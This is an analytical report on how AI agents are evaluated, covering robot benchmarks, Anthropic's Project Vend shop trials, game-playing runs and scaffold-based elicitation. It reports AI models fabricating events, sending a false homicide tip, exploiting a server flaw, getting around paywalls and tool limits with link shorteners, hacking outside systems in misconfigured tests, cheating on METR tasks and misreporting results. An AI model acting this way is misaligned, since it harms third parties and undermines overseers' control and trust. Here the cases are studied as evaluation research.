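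Galbot's team also had Astra supervise the trained policy π0.5, and together they succeeded in 48% of the RoboDojo attempts. π0.5 produced about 86% of the movements. Judging by published results for similar tasks, it would have succeeded about 16% of the time on its own. π0.5 was especially useful for handling cloth. The pair scored 100 out of 100 at folding clothes, while Astra alone scored 40. At sorting objects by type, however, Astra alone scored 100 and the pair scored 71.

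On RoboLab, a simpler benchmark, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and in 46 of 50 with π0.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the ten tasks involved one arm picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. The joint team found only moderate success on RoboLab, perhaps because it tested different tasks.

### Delay, cost and precision

Galbot had Astra plan a simulated humanoid's movements over obstacles, and the results show that the model is far from controlling a body in real time. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each. The calls added up to about 2 hours and 46 minutes, so the team paused the simulation during each one. Even with the pauses, none of the five attempts reached the goal.

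Williams spoke to robotics researchers who disagreed about how much this matters. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought that one large model might eventually both reason and move a robot well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it reacts slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on the robot, which would still need its own small model in case the internet connection failed. Faster computers could weaken both objections, but in 2026 they are good reasons not to use Astra for tasks that require quick reactions.

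The cost of a successful attempt depends greatly on the task. In VIA's simulated tasks, a success cost an average of about $3.20 with Astra and $16.30 with Fable 5. These figures exclude failed attempts, which often ran until the time limit. When Astra worked alone, Galbot's 50 RoboDojo attempts used 1.13 billion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The joint team estimates from its own runs that a million tokens cost about a dollar. If that rate holds for Galbot's runs, each of Astra's 13 successes cost about $87. When π0.5 proposed the movements, the estimate falls to about $26 per success, because the pair used fewer tokens and succeeded more often.

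Physical robots can cost even more. On the hardest tasks in a version of RoboDojo that uses real robots, the best language model in Playground's index completed about one in ten, at $115 and 30 minutes per completed task. Playground projects that if progress since September 2026 continues for a year, the figures will be nine in ten, $12 and three minutes. Three months of data seems a weak basis for this projection, especially because two models released eight days apart produced most of that progress. Playground also offers to evaluate companies' models, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

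Precision was the weak point in nearly every test. FAEA never inserted a peg into a hole, even with exact coordinates. On a benchmark by Zhou, Hou and colleagues of movements that combine turning and shifting an object accurately, Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time. On real robots it was reliable at simple picking and placing, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall, and some of its grasps were unsafe. In Galbot's tests of simulated hands with separate fingers, Astra averaged 16.6 points out of 100, compared with 44.2 for π0.5, which had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task.

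VIA's trial on a physical robot with an arm and a wheeled base was an exception. Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at five tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling a thin lamp chain. Hu and colleagues did not repeat that trial without the virtual gripper, so nobody knows how much the gripper helped. The difference from Zhou, Hou and colleagues' 40% could equally come from the tasks, because Zhou, Hou and colleagues chose some of theirs to expose problems with precise movement.

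### Could robots improve without changing?

Four days after Astra's release, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola argued in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that robot abilities could spread faster than people expected. Companies usually develop software separately for each type of robot, which takes time and effort. A general-purpose model runs in a data center and can use a robot as it uses a calculator or a web browser. The robot then needs only an internet connection and software that lets the model read its sensors and send it commands. Isola accepts that such models still perform far worse than dedicated systems, but argues that they could make a great many existing robots somewhat more capable at once.

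Project Fetch supports part of this argument. There was no special version of Opus 4.7 for that robot, yet the model was receiving pictures and sending commands within minutes of a researcher plugging in a laptop. HomeBody supports it less well. Its humanoid needed a library of working skills, and an iPhone supplemented the robot's sensors. An old factory arm with no camera would need at least a camera. Many machines also do jobs where a delay of several seconds would be dangerous.

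Isola notes that the connection between model and robot could be vulnerable to hackers, but he expects engineers to overcome the delays and the lower reliability. If they do, a test of a robot can go out of date while the robot sits unused in a warehouse, because the model that can control its motors and grippers may have changed since the test.

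## What do low-stakes trials of software agents show?

Developers let software agents run small shops and play old video games because the work lasts for weeks and failure does little harm. Most benchmarks give an agent one well-defined job and end when the job is done. An agent running a shop has to keep track of stock, suppliers and customers, decide what to do next without waiting for instructions, and deal with the results of earlier mistakes.

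Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that a model's economic value depends on how long it can work without a person stepping in. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had already built a test of this called Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic chose a shop because the two companies wanted to see how the simulated work carried over to a real business.

### Phase one: the shop loses money

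The shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

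Claudius quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refused orders for sensitive items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius took its steepest loss by buying many of these cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

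Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One questioned the point of a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

The oddest episode began on March 31, when Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. It returned to normal after deciding that it had all been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. It happened once in about a month, so a shorter trial could easily have missed it.

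Anthropic thought that many of the mistakes very likely came from the scaffold, and that better prompts and business tools would fix them.

### Phase two: the shop makes money

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes what happened after the company made such changes. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. It also added instructions to check prices and delivery times before replying to a request.

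Two more agents joined the shop. Clothius designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Seymour Cash was Claudius's chief executive and set its sales targets.

Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. But it still couldn't reliably make a profit, even on its most popular items.

Judging Cash by one good number would be misleading. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. However, Cash also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it denied them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of working. In one message, Cash miscalculated the gap between $2,649.20 of revenue and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.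 Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

The agents were still easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try the setups from both phases. Mia Sato of The Verge reports that the newspaper's staff persuaded the agent to give away almost everything, and that it ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish.

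*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) compares the two phases of the shop trial with a later experiment in a marketplace, where Claude again dealt with real goods and real money.

### Which change helped?

The two phases alone don't show why the shop became profitable. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and the employees who shopped there had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. To find the cause of a failure, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

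Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, and the possible explanations suggest different experiments. Sonnet 3.7 may have been bad at business, or the scaffold may have made costs too hard to look up. The task may also have been unusually hard, because many customers were trying to trick the shopkeeper.

| What to change | What to keep | What it would mean if the losses stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Use Sonnet 4.5 | Old tools, same customers | The old model was a cause of the losses |
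| Display the cost of every item | Sonnet 3.7, same customers | The old model could set sensible prices once it had the information |
| Serve ordinary shoppers | Sonnet 3.7, old tools | The old model could run a shop whose customers don't play tricks |

One of these changes could matter even if the losses continued after it. Sonnet 3.7 might have sold cubes too cheaply both because it lacked information about their cost and because it lowered prices when customers pleaded. Fixing either problem alone would then have left it losing money, so researchers would need to test the changes in combination. Testing all eight combinations of two models, two sets of tools and two kinds of customers would take eight months in a single shop, at a month each. A simulation such as Vending-Bench could run all eight at once, many times over, but with simulated customers.

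Smaller experiments could explain particular mistakes. When Claudius went back to offering discount codes, it may have lost track of its decision to stop, or it may have remembered the decision and given in anyway. Putting the decision at the top of every prompt would help to show which happened. If the model still offered the codes, the cause couldn't be a missing reminder. Researchers could also ask the model behind the onion contract, in a new session, whether the contract was legal. If it named the law, the agents had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, much as Codex failed to notice botched robot tasks that the same model could recognize in photographs.

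Anthropic considers the instruction to check prices and delivery times one of its most effective changes. There was no controlled comparison, but the claim is believable because Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, as one would expect, and both were more realistic.

### The Pokémon runs

Controlled comparisons are easier in a video game, because researchers can start every model from the same point with the same tools. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. An older model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, never left the house where the game begins. A fairly simple scaffold gave Claude pictures of the screen, basic memory, and commands for pressing buttons and moving around.

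In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue, but it had much more help. Joel Z, an independent engineer, had built a scaffold that read information from the game's memory and kept a text map of the places Gemini had explored. Gemini could also use separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder-pushing puzzles. Joel Z warned against treating the run as a benchmark or comparing it directly with Claude's, because the two models had different tools and information.

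The comparison between the two Claude models is therefore decent evidence that the newer one was better at the game. Comparing Claude with Gemini gives only weak evidence about the models, since Gemini's text map removed much of the difficulty of reading a small, blocky picture. Measuring the map's effect would require giving it to Claude or taking it away from Gemini. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 shows that the scaffold could matter a lot even for one model. Gemini took about 810 hours to finish the game while Joel Z was still adjusting the scaffold, and about half as long in a second run with the finished version.

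### What low stakes leave out

An office shop has no determined adversaries. Anthropic's staff tricked Claudius for fun, and some tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price, but a professional fraudster would have tried much harder to get them. The results of phase two therefore probably overstate how well Claudius would run a shop open to the whole internet. They may understate how well it would do in an ordinary office, where most people just want a drink and few would try to convince it, as one employee did, that the staff had elected a colleague named Mihir as the shop's chief executive.

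Human oversight also prevented most lasting losses in the trial. The people overseeing the project took control back from Mihir, and Claudius could not pay for anything without a person's approval. These interventions ended mistakes that might otherwise have kept costing money, so the shop did better than it would have without supervision. But low stakes can also make a trial understate what a model can do, because people have little reason to prepare the trial carefully. In phase one, Claudius had no customer database and no easy way to see what its stock had cost. A company trusting an agent with a warehouse would probably have fixed both problems before opening.

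Nobody was accountable for the results either. A human shopkeeper who gave away the stock would risk being fired, and a company whose agent signed an illegal contract could end up in court. A manager with that much to lose would probably check the accounts every day and catch many errors, so an agent in a real business might do better than Claudius, but the business would have to pay the manager. Anthropic says its agents still needed a great deal of human support, which is easy to overlook if one considers only the shop's profits.

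### Does passing a test mean the work is usable?

Success on a test can overstate how much useful work an agent does. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the automated tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed the code by the standards of the people who maintain such projects, and found none that was ready to use without changes. Even code that worked was often untidy or lacked documentation or tests of its own.

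Some of that gap may be under-elicitation, since better instructions or another round of revision might have produced the missing documentation. The code still had some value, because a programmer could have finished it. But a company that read only the 38% figure would have overestimated how much of its programmers' time it would save.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete freelance projects to a client's standard. Its 240 projects are real jobs that paid professionals have already completed, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Scale Labs has three people compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it meets the standard. When the index was released, the best agent met it on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports newer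 rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Fable 5's score was at first provisional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the testers had evaluated only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, and that it had completed 16.1% of them. If it had failed every remaining project, its rate would have been 14.6%, still far ahead of the other models.

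The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from both better models and the testers' improvements to the scaffold. Agents now get up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticizes the work before they submit it. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is a better guide to progress in the models, since both used the same scaffold. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 costs more to run, and the testers set both budgets so that agents would seldom run out.

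The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. The Center adjusted this automated judge until it agreed with the human judges on the overall success rate of four older models, then used it to score two newer ones.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

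The judge ranked the models well but greatly exaggerated how much the new ones had improved, perhaps partly because newer models are better at producing work that looks finished. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. To notice the 3D model's flaws, a judge has to open the file in the right program and inspect it, and agents are still worst at this sort of computer work.

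The index can also understate how useful an agent is. A client who received a nearly acceptable floor plan would probably ask for corrections, but work that needs corrections doesn't count toward the automation rate. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job.

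The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, mistaking the effect of the low budget for a lack of ability.

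Hong and colleagues had dropped one simple task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That is reasonable for a test of what remains to be automated, but the average therefore leaves out a job Epoch already partly hands over to AI. In a November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard for employees.

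### When a harmless trial reaches real websites

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, it had to invent and carry out tasks for randomly chosen webpages, one of which had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Haiku wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

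The false tip that Claude submitted about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide did little damage, because the site's records listed it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behavior along with three others. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.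 That explanation doesn't fit the false tip well, since nothing was stopping Haiku from completing its task. A gap in the instructions and bad judgment explain it better. Anthropic could test this by running Haiku on a copy of the page with and without a rule against submitting forms.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was live. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

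These accidents are unusually good evidence of ability because all four attacks worked outside the laboratory, whereas an attack that works on a practice system might not. But four successes can't show how often Claude would get into a well-defended system.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Copies of websites are much safer to test on, but their makers have to think of what to include and might not have thought of a form for tips about murders.

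## How much do better prompts, tools and more computing time add?

Without retraining the model, evaluators can often raise an agent's score by rewording its instructions, giving it better tools or letting it work for longer. The gain ranges from almost nothing to most of the final score. Nobody can be sure in advance how large it will be, so evaluators have to search for improvements without tuning the agent to one particular test.

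### How evaluators look for a better score

In 2024 METR, the nonprofit that later reviewed Claude's code for software projects, published guidelines for this search. Evaluators start with two sets of tasks, one for practice and one held back for the final test. They give the model their best scaffold, which includes at least a command line, room to reason in writing, and a way to handle tasks whose record grows too long for the model to read at once. They run the model on the practice tasks, then review each failure and classify it.

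| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off the end of the instructions | Fix it, even during the final test |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let it count in the final test |
| Tradeoff: the fix might do harm on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of time | Either fix it wherever it appears, or fix it only on the practice tasks |

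Evaluators who keep rewriting a prompt until the agent passes may end up writing the answers into it, so they need to hold some tasks back for testing. METR treats a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the held-back tasks as a warning that this has happened.

By METR's criteria, a failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, usually erred by being too generous, and its customers noticed. Under these criteria, better instructions should have removed much of the problem, as Anthropic also suspected.

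METR lets evaluators count a run as a success if the only thing that stopped it was a spurious failure, such as the model refusing the task. This is generous, since the model might have failed anyway. Fixing the problem and running the task again takes longer but gives better evidence.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to prove them wrong. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

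Classifying failures takes judgment, which can greatly affect the result. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. In some runs Sol tried to cheat, and those runs give little evidence of whether it could have done the tasks honestly. When METR counted them as failures, as it normally does, the estimate was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, and when it left them out, it was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

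*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the AI Security Institute, the UK government's main body for testing advanced models, runs these experiments. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a small pilot and keep test material out of the practice tasks. They fix glaring failures, try prompting techniques that might help, and record the ones that didn't so that colleagues don't repeat them. They also vary the amount of elicitation to represent different attackers. An amateur might type simple questions, while a well-funded group could run many agents at once, so the same model can pose quite different risks depending on who uses it.

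Reading a model's failed attempts doesn't always reveal why it failed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of two models that had scored below 0.5% on the puzzle games. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine the attempts of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also thought at length about each move and made little progress. Sol looked like a poor learner until OpenAI's staff checked the test software and found it was deleting the model's reasoning.

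### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain from a new prompt on a mathematics test isn't necessarily as valuable as a ten-point gain from a new tool on a coding test. To compare such gains, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute the model would have needed to perform as well without it.

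Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and a better prompt raises its score to 50%. If a model would need five times as much training compute to reach 50% without that prompt, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, without running experiments of their own, for cases in which a small model with some improvement beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer had 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved results on these tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

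| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Put a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Ask the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Use an agent scaffold called LATS | More than 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
| Generate 100 answers and let a trained checker choose | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

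Only the checker in the last row requires any training, and it takes about 0.05% of the compute used to train the original model.

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains of more than five times, and several had gains of well over twenty times. The AI Security Institute refers to research showing gains of between five and twenty times. If it means this survey, that range is misleading, because it leaves out the largest gains and many of the survey's figures are minimums.

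These gains also apply only to particular tests. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not with translation, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. OpenAI's early work on training models to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests.

By late 2026 the estimates were too old to apply to new models. They come largely from models of the GPT-3 generation, which usually didn't reason step by step unless asked, so asking them to helped a lot. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so the same request probably adds much less. The definition is still useful, but it's hard to apply to a new commercial model because a researcher would need a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, and companies rarely publish one.

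### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR compared the value of a company's own training with that of later work by outsiders. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game and answering research questions. The agents got up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need.

With a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, succeeded 30% of the time with the same scaffold. METR then added better prompts, tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance.

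METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its maker has trained it well for this kind of work. A poor scaffold can easily make the model look less capable, though. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of OpenAI's training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It may also understate what outsiders could achieve, since METR could retrain the model only through OpenAI's limited public service and left out many obvious techniques. The result is decent evidence about GPT-4 in 2023, but it doesn't show that the gain will also be small with the next model.

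### Does more computing time help?

METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Such a plateau may be due to the scaffold as much as the model, because an agent that forgets its earlier work gains little from extra time.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each move. ARC Prize used both its standard software, which keeps only brief notes that the model selects to carry forward, and OpenAI's adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning.

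| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, for $48,090 | 98.4%, for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |

With the standard software, more thinking before each move raised Astra's scores a great deal. It also lowered the total cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. With the adapter, more thinking made almost no difference because the scores were already close to 100%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. At medium effort, the tests with the standard software cost more than twice as much as those with the adapter and produced less than half the score. Much of the extra money probably paid for Astra to repeat reasoning it had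 already done.

Extra computing time, like extra attempts, helps most when something can recognize a success. The trained checker in the 2023 survey made it worthwhile to generate 100 answers to a mathematics question. In cybersecurity, a successful attack is easy to recognize because it gives the attacker access, so a hacking agent tested with a small budget may score well below what it could do with a large one. An evaluator who wants to know what a rich attacker could achieve has to spend a similar amount.

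A better scaffold often uses more computing time, which makes it hard to tell which of the two raised a score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tests this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. In some runs, the agent could keep refining its play but its scaffold stayed fixed. In others, software could also change the scaffold's memory, or its memory, skills and tools. The paper reports clear benefits from changing the scaffold in this setting, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

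### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 100% with OpenAI's adapter, according to ARC Prize's statement in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also stresses that the perfect score required the adapter.

Astra's score of about 70% with the standard software depends on how many moves it used, so it isn't the percentage of games it solved. *ARC-AGI-3* scores each level by comparing the model's number of moves, a, with a good human player's, h. The score for the level is (h/a)², so a model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The formula also gives a small bonus for beating the human baseline, and later levels count for more than earlier ones.

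A model that finished every level but took 19% more moves than the baseline each time would score about 70%. A model that played most games perfectly and failed the rest completely could get the same score. The 30-point gap between Astra's two results could come from slightly wasteful play, from a few games it never solved, or from both. Squaring also increases the penalty for the moves a model wastes when it forgets a rule and has to rediscover it.

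The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the help of added software, and GPT-5.6 Sol was run on the same test with and without much the same help. Sol's results show that Constantin's headline is wrong to attribute Astra's score to the software and not to the model.

| Model | Without its earlier reasoning | With its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
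| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the model first adds 49 points, and then changing the software adds 37. In the opposite order, the software adds 25 points and the model adds 62. No single way to divide the credit is correct, but the newer model adds more in either order. These figures are approximate because the sets of games differ. Sol scored even lower, 7.8%, on the private games with the standard software, so the table probably understates the improvement in the model.

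Constantin is right to object to another comparison. Many people, including writers at Constantin's own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that only Astra had the adapter. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately and labels each one. Its cofounder, François Chollet, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons unfair, but was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

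### When does help become part of the answer?

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games rose as the software gave it more help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the most elaborate version of this software, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

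| What the software provides | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| A record of recent moves, with brief notes | 13.3% |
| The model's own earlier reasoning and summaries of old history | 38.3% |
| A method for working out the rules and planning | 95.4% |
| The recorded moves of human players, with no model needed | 100% |

Keeping the model's reasoning removes an obstacle without adding information about the games, and the similar adapter for Astra worked on private games that outsiders can't study. The recorded human moves, by contrast, give the model the answers.

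Schema is harder to classify. Sol still had to work out the rules of every game, which is most of the challenge, but it didn't have to think of writing them down as a program. Zeng and colleagues also ran Sol again, with more reasoning, on every game where it had scored below 80, and kept the better result, so part of the gain may come from a second try. Sol could master these games when told how to approach them, but the 95.4% is poor evidence of how it would approach an unfamiliar problem without that advice.

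GPT-6 Astra needed less advice. ARC Prize observed that it described the games' mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning. In effect, the newer model used on its own the method that Schema had supplied to Sol.

Practice on the test games also makes a score harder to interpret. *The Trinity* (2026) reports that four rounds of improvements to the scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's success rate on the public games from 22.4% to 53.6%, without changing the model. But the software drew advice from five practice trials on the benchmark, and for each test case the researchers used whichever version of the scaffold had scored best. The result shows what Opus 5 could do after practice, which is useful to know for a job it will repeat every day. It would probably do worse on a game it had never seen.

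Testing the same scaffold with several models can help show whether a gain depends on the model. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had AI agents write scaffolds and then tested each with three models. MiniMax M3 averaged 0.34 with a scaffold written by Opus 5.5, compared with 0.11 with Anthropic's Claude Code. The other two models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, did worse with that scaffold than with Claude Code. An evaluator who had tried it only with Kimi K3 would have thought it useless. However, each model attempted only five tasks, so one additional success could account for most of MiniMax M3's gain.

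A well-designed scaffold can also greatly improve a weaker model's results. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model to run on a single graphics card and had it record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. The best entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. ARC Prize's *Results* lists another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 5.81% in October. The models and games differ, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much the scaffold added. Frieder also used weights with further training in one of the selected entries, and credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

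### Is there a capability overhang?

A capability overhang consists of capabilities that existing models have but nobody has yet elicited. People who think it is large point out that companies begin work on the next model long before anyone has fully explored the current one. People who think it is small reply that companies now give models a lot of practice at using tools and finishing long tasks, and so do much of the elicitation before release. That argument is strongest for coding, which brings in a lot of money, and weaker for running a shop, which few companies have tried hard to teach.

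METR's experiment suggests that GPT-4 had little untapped ability left for outsiders to find, while the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol had much more, at least in puzzle games. A fair test would be to give last year's models the best scaffolds available now and see whether they match this year's. In the robot tests at Stanford, Sol with the virtual gripper came fairly close to Astra without it, but written instructions barely helped Sol with the hardest block-building task. The size of the overhang seems to depend heavily on the task.

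Outside evaluators have disadvantages. OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning private, so ARC Prize could preserve it between moves only by using features that OpenAI provides. Chollet said that the two organizations had repeatedly discussed how best to test the models. Outside evaluators' budgets are also limited. ARC Prize's policy caps each evaluation run at $10,000, yet one of its runs of Astra with the standard software cost $48,090. A small nonprofit can't spend that much on every model, let alone try dozens of scaffolds.

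But a company's own scaffold isn't always the best one. Sol scored 95.4% with Schema on the same public games where it scored 38.3% with OpenAI's setup. OpenAI wanted settings that suit all its customers, while Zeng and colleagues could concentrate on one kind of puzzle. Outsiders who care about a single task, including criminals, can do the same. An evaluator who tests only the company's standard product may miss abilities that these outsiders would find.

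Gains can appear quickly. ARC Prize's results page dates Sol's 7.8% to July 9, 2026. OpenAI published its higher score on July 29, and Zeng and colleagues reported theirs the same month. Opus 5 first appeared on the page on July 24, and *The Trinity* followed in October. By then the page listed a newer Anthropic model, Sonnet 5.5, at 72.4%. Work on an old model can therefore continue for months, but by the time it succeeds, many users may have a better one.

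Companies also build the best ideas from scaffolds into their models. The ARC-AGI-3 paper cites step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. The paper predicted in March 2026 that this would continue. If it does, the score a skilled team gets from today's model may indicate what ordinary users will get from the next one. The AI Security Institute is interested in using elicitation for such forecasts. Zeng and colleagues' results from July would have been a good guide to Astra's in September. But most of the progress after METR's 38% came from new models and new training, so that figure would not have helped much in predicting what agents could do two years later.

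## Does further training reveal an ability or teach a new one?

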